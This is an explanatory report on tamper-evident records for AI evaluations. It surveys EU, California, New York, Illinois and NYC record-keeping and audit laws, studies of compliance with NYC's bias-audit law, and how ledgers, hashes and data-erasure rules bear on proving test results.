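Logs can support the audit's evidence as well as its report. Suppose a company withheld the scores of its three best internal models to look as if it were slowing down. If it had registered every model's scores under consecutive numbers as training finished, the auditor would see that three were missing. The auditor could also register its plan in advance, so that readers could see if the company later dropped a check. METR voluntarily disclosed the dropped check on computing power, but an auditor more worried about future access might not. If records were too sensitive to hand over, the auditor could analyze them in an enclave, as in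 the double-blind pilots.

That computing check would also have needed human judgement. Anthropic could register signed daily totals of the computing used for safety work and for making models more capable, and hardware measurements could confirm that the totals covered every chip. But an experiment that teaches a model to find security flaws could count as either kind of work, and the auditor would have to read the experiment to decide.

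## Record-keeping laws and how well they are followed

METR could study Anthropic's records because the company agreed to give it access. The European Union and several US states and cities have passed laws that require developers of some kinds of AI to write and keep evaluation records. The main laws don't require the records to be tamper-evident, so a developer can comply by keeping an ordinary file that it could later edit without anyone noticing.

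| | Applies from | What must exist before release or use | Who can see it | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | Technical documentation with test reports | Authorities that ask | 10 years |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | August 2025, for developers that sign | Documentation, and a safety report for the most powerful models | Mainly the EU's AI Office | 10 years |
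| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A report summarising tests for catastrophic risk | Everyone, apart from redactions | 5 years for redacted information |
| New York State's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | The same | The same |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | July 2023 | A bias audit from the past year | Everyone can see a summary | Online until six months after the last use |

The table leaves out Illinois, whose SB 315 largely follows California's law but adds an annual audit.

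### Test reports under the EU AI Act

The lender's model would be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Its technical documentation must describe the tests, the test data, and the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

That is as close as the Act comes to tamper-evidence. The lender chooses the date, the signature need not be cryptographic, and no outsider has to receive the report or its hash at the time, so the lender could backdate the report.

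Before release, the developer must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers of credit-scoring and hiring systems do this check themselves, so the first outsider to read the lender's file may be an official who asks for it after the model has begun rejecting applicants. The main deterrent against giving that official a doctored file is the fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which can reach €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

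High-risk systems must automatically create operating logs while in use, and these are separate from test reports. A test report might give a fairness gap of 0.05 on 2,000 applicants, whereas a log might show that the system refused one particular applicant on 3 March. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, unless other rules apply (banks follow financial services law). An applicant who sues after a year might find that the company still has the test report but no longer has the log showing which version of the system made the decision.

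These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For example, a private lender that introduces its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to write the file.

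The Act also lets the developer choose the fairness measure. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the lack of quantifiable fairness metrics and propose a public dashboard of standard ones, perhaps with blockchain-based checks. They cite the 2021 draft, and the final text at least requires developers to state which metrics they used. Requiring one measure for every use would be a mistake because reasonable measures can conflict, but the Act could have required developers to register their choice before testing.

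### General-purpose models

The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. Many large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signatories document each model and, for the most powerful ones, normally give the AI Office a report on risks and safety tests by the release date. (The AI Office is the EU body that supervises these models.)

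The code also commits signatories to protecting their documentation from "unintended alterations". That covers damage from a failed disk or a careless employee, but it does not clearly cover a developer that edits the file on purpose. Signing the code also does not establish that a developer complies with the Act. According to the July amendment, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

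The amendment lets the AI Office order some companies, mainly those that build products on their own general-purpose models, to retain any documents it needs. Such an order can prevent later deletion, but it can't reveal that someone had already edited a test report. A hash registered at the time of the test could reveal such an edit.

### Safety reports in three US states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not cover ordinary fairness tests or the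 lender.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years. Because the law requires only summaries, most of the detailed results are left out of the published document rather than redacted from it, so the retention clause doesn't require developers to keep them.

New York's original RAISE Act had a stronger rule. It would have required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as they deployed a model plus five years, according to Alston & Bird. Developers would also have had to keep test results for the same period, in enough detail for others to replicate the tests. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text before it took effect. The replacement requires the same transparency reports as California's law,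 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If a statement is disputed, a dated hash of the internal results could help show what the developer knew when it published its summary.

In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028, and whistleblower protections start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

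An Illinois auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and reported the results accurately. That would be good evidence for computation and completeness, but not for validity, because the tests could still be poor measures of danger. The audit is also annual, so a developer could release a model months before the auditor examines how it was tested.

### Federal tests with secret criteria

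The US federal government tests some advanced models under a voluntary framework. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the updated version. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects that outsiders won't know which companies take part, what criteria the evaluators use, who gets early access to models, or what the tests find. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that often criticizes regulation.

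Some secrecy is reasonable, as Londoño accepts, because details of a test could help someone plan a cyberattack. Hiding the definition of a covered model is harder to justify. If officials won't publish their criteria, they could publish a hash of them before each test. A court or congressional committee with access to the document could then check that nobody had changed the criteria after seeing the result. The public still couldn't judge whether the criteria were good.

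### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best field evidence of what happens when a law requires companies to publish fairness audits. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, post a summary online, and notify candidates.

The audits report each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The lender's approval rates would give 0.47/0.52, or 0.90. Many US employers aim for at least 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal anti-discrimination practice, but the city's law sets no minimum.

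For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as job seekers would. The researchers started with a list of 568 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They removed those with no plausible presence near the city, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

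| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These figures may overstate compliance, because the researchers added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot that summer. Without those employers, the sample would probably have contained fewer than 18 audits. On the other hand, the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

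It doesn't follow that the other 95% broke the law. The study gives seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
5. It has an audit and has decided not to post it.
6. It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
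7. It has posted the documents where people are unlikely to find them.

Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. This means two employers can use the same software when only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

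### Audits that nobody posts

Some employers seem to withhold finished audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The auditors thought that many, if not most, tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

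Employers have a strong incentive to withhold bad audit results. The city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could be used as evidence in one. A more favourable explanation is that employers with bad results fixed or dropped their tools before publishing anything, as the law's supporters hoped. The published audits can't show which explanation is right.

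If an employer withheld an audit, signing and timestamping it and registering its hash in a transparency log would have made no difference to applicants. Logging helps more when reports are removed after publication. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that 25 companies had posted audits by that September and that two had later removed them. A log that stored the reports themselves would have preserved both.

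### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The number of complaints may be a poor measure of compliance. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's help line, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

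The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies. When the state's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. They questioned the quality of some audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The department could also consult the city's technology office but seldom did, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

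These were potential violations, and one company could account for several. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The comparison is therefore evidence that the city checked published audits poorly, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers had illegally published nothing.

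The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the department had mostly examined companies that were willing to publish.

The city could reduce the uncertainty by creating a single public register, which the law currently lacks. Every employer above a certain size would file an audit, a signed statement that it uses no such tool, or a signed explanation of why its tool is exempt. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and if an employer filed a false statement, investigators would have a specific claim to disprove. This would burden many employers that have no such tools, but filing a one-line statement takes very little effort.

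The EU has adopted part of this idea. A developer that claims an exemption for a system on the high-risk list must register the system and identify the exemption, but the July amendment removed the requirement to briefly summarize the reasons.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about automated tools but not to audit them. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a reason to keep favourable results and little reason to keep the rest. If an employer registered its tests in advance, a court could see whether it was presenting all of them.

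### What a ledger entry proves in court

How a company stores its records can also affect who has to prove what. Since 2024, the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, has included rules for electronic ledgers. Under these rules, a court may not reject an entry as evidence merely because it is electronic or because the ledger does not meet the regulation's requirements for a "qualified" ledger.

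The court presumes that an entry in a "qualified" electronic ledger is intact and in its correct place in the sequence, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence. To qualify, a ledger must identify where each entry came from and make any later change immediately detectable. One or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies that EU governments supervise, must also create and manage it.

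Bitcoin and Ethereum don't qualify, because anyone can help run them. A transparency log could qualify, since the regulation doesn't require a blockchain. A lender that only needs to prove a date could use a qualified electronic timestamp instead, because EU courts presume that its date and time are accurate.

The presumption would apply to a made-up score as well as a real one. The court would still need evidence that someone ran the test, that the tested model made the disputed decision, and that the lender had disclosed its other relevant results. If the ledger held only a hash, the lender would also have to produce the original file. For an old entry, the court might need to know whether anyone had renewed the signatures in time.

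Vermont's 2016 law on blockchain evidence presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic, but it explicitly does not extend that presumption to the truth of the record's contents.

### Permanent ledgers and the right to erasure

A permanent ledger can conflict with EU data protection law, which lets people ask a company to erase personal data it no longer needs. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim, so a loan applicant usually can't force a lender to destroy evidence during a lawsuit. But an entry on a public blockchain will still be there when those reasons expire.

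The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The board generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data protection principles. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to respect people's rights.

The usual solution is to keep the data in an ordinary database and put only hashes on the ledger. The board warns that a hash of personal data can also be personal data. For example, if the lender hashed each applicant's name, date of birth and decision together, someone who knew the name and date of birth could work out the decision, unless the hash also covered a secret random number.

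If the lender later deletes the applicant's file, the random number and all copies, the hash left on the ledger reveals practically nothing about the applicant and no longer helps to prove anything about them.

The lender can limit the loss by making a separate commitment for each applicant and combining the commitments in a Merkle tree. If 20 of the 1,000 people in group B have their data erased, a court can still verify the other 980 records and count the approvals among them. The 20 missing people could all have been approved or all refused, so the court can determine the group's approval rate only to within a range of two percentage points, which is a large uncertainty when the disputed gap is five points.

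The EU's July amendment creates a harder problem for fairness tests. It allows developers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only when strictly necessary. They must delete this data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If groups A and B are ethnic groups, the lender will have to keep its test report for ten years, but within months it may have to delete the data showing who belonged to which group. A court could then confirm that the report was unchanged but couldn't recalculate the gap between the groups.

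A zero-knowledge proof made before the applicants' records were deleted would still let the court verify that the committed model gave a gap of 0.05 on the committed audit set, because checking the proof doesn't require the records.

The amendment also prohibits other parties from accessing the sensitive data. This could make outside audits difficult, because an auditor who received the applicants' ethnicity would seem to be another party. An enclave that released only the final gap might satisfy the rule, since the auditor would never see the data. But the amendment doesn't specify whether running an auditor's program on the data counts as access.
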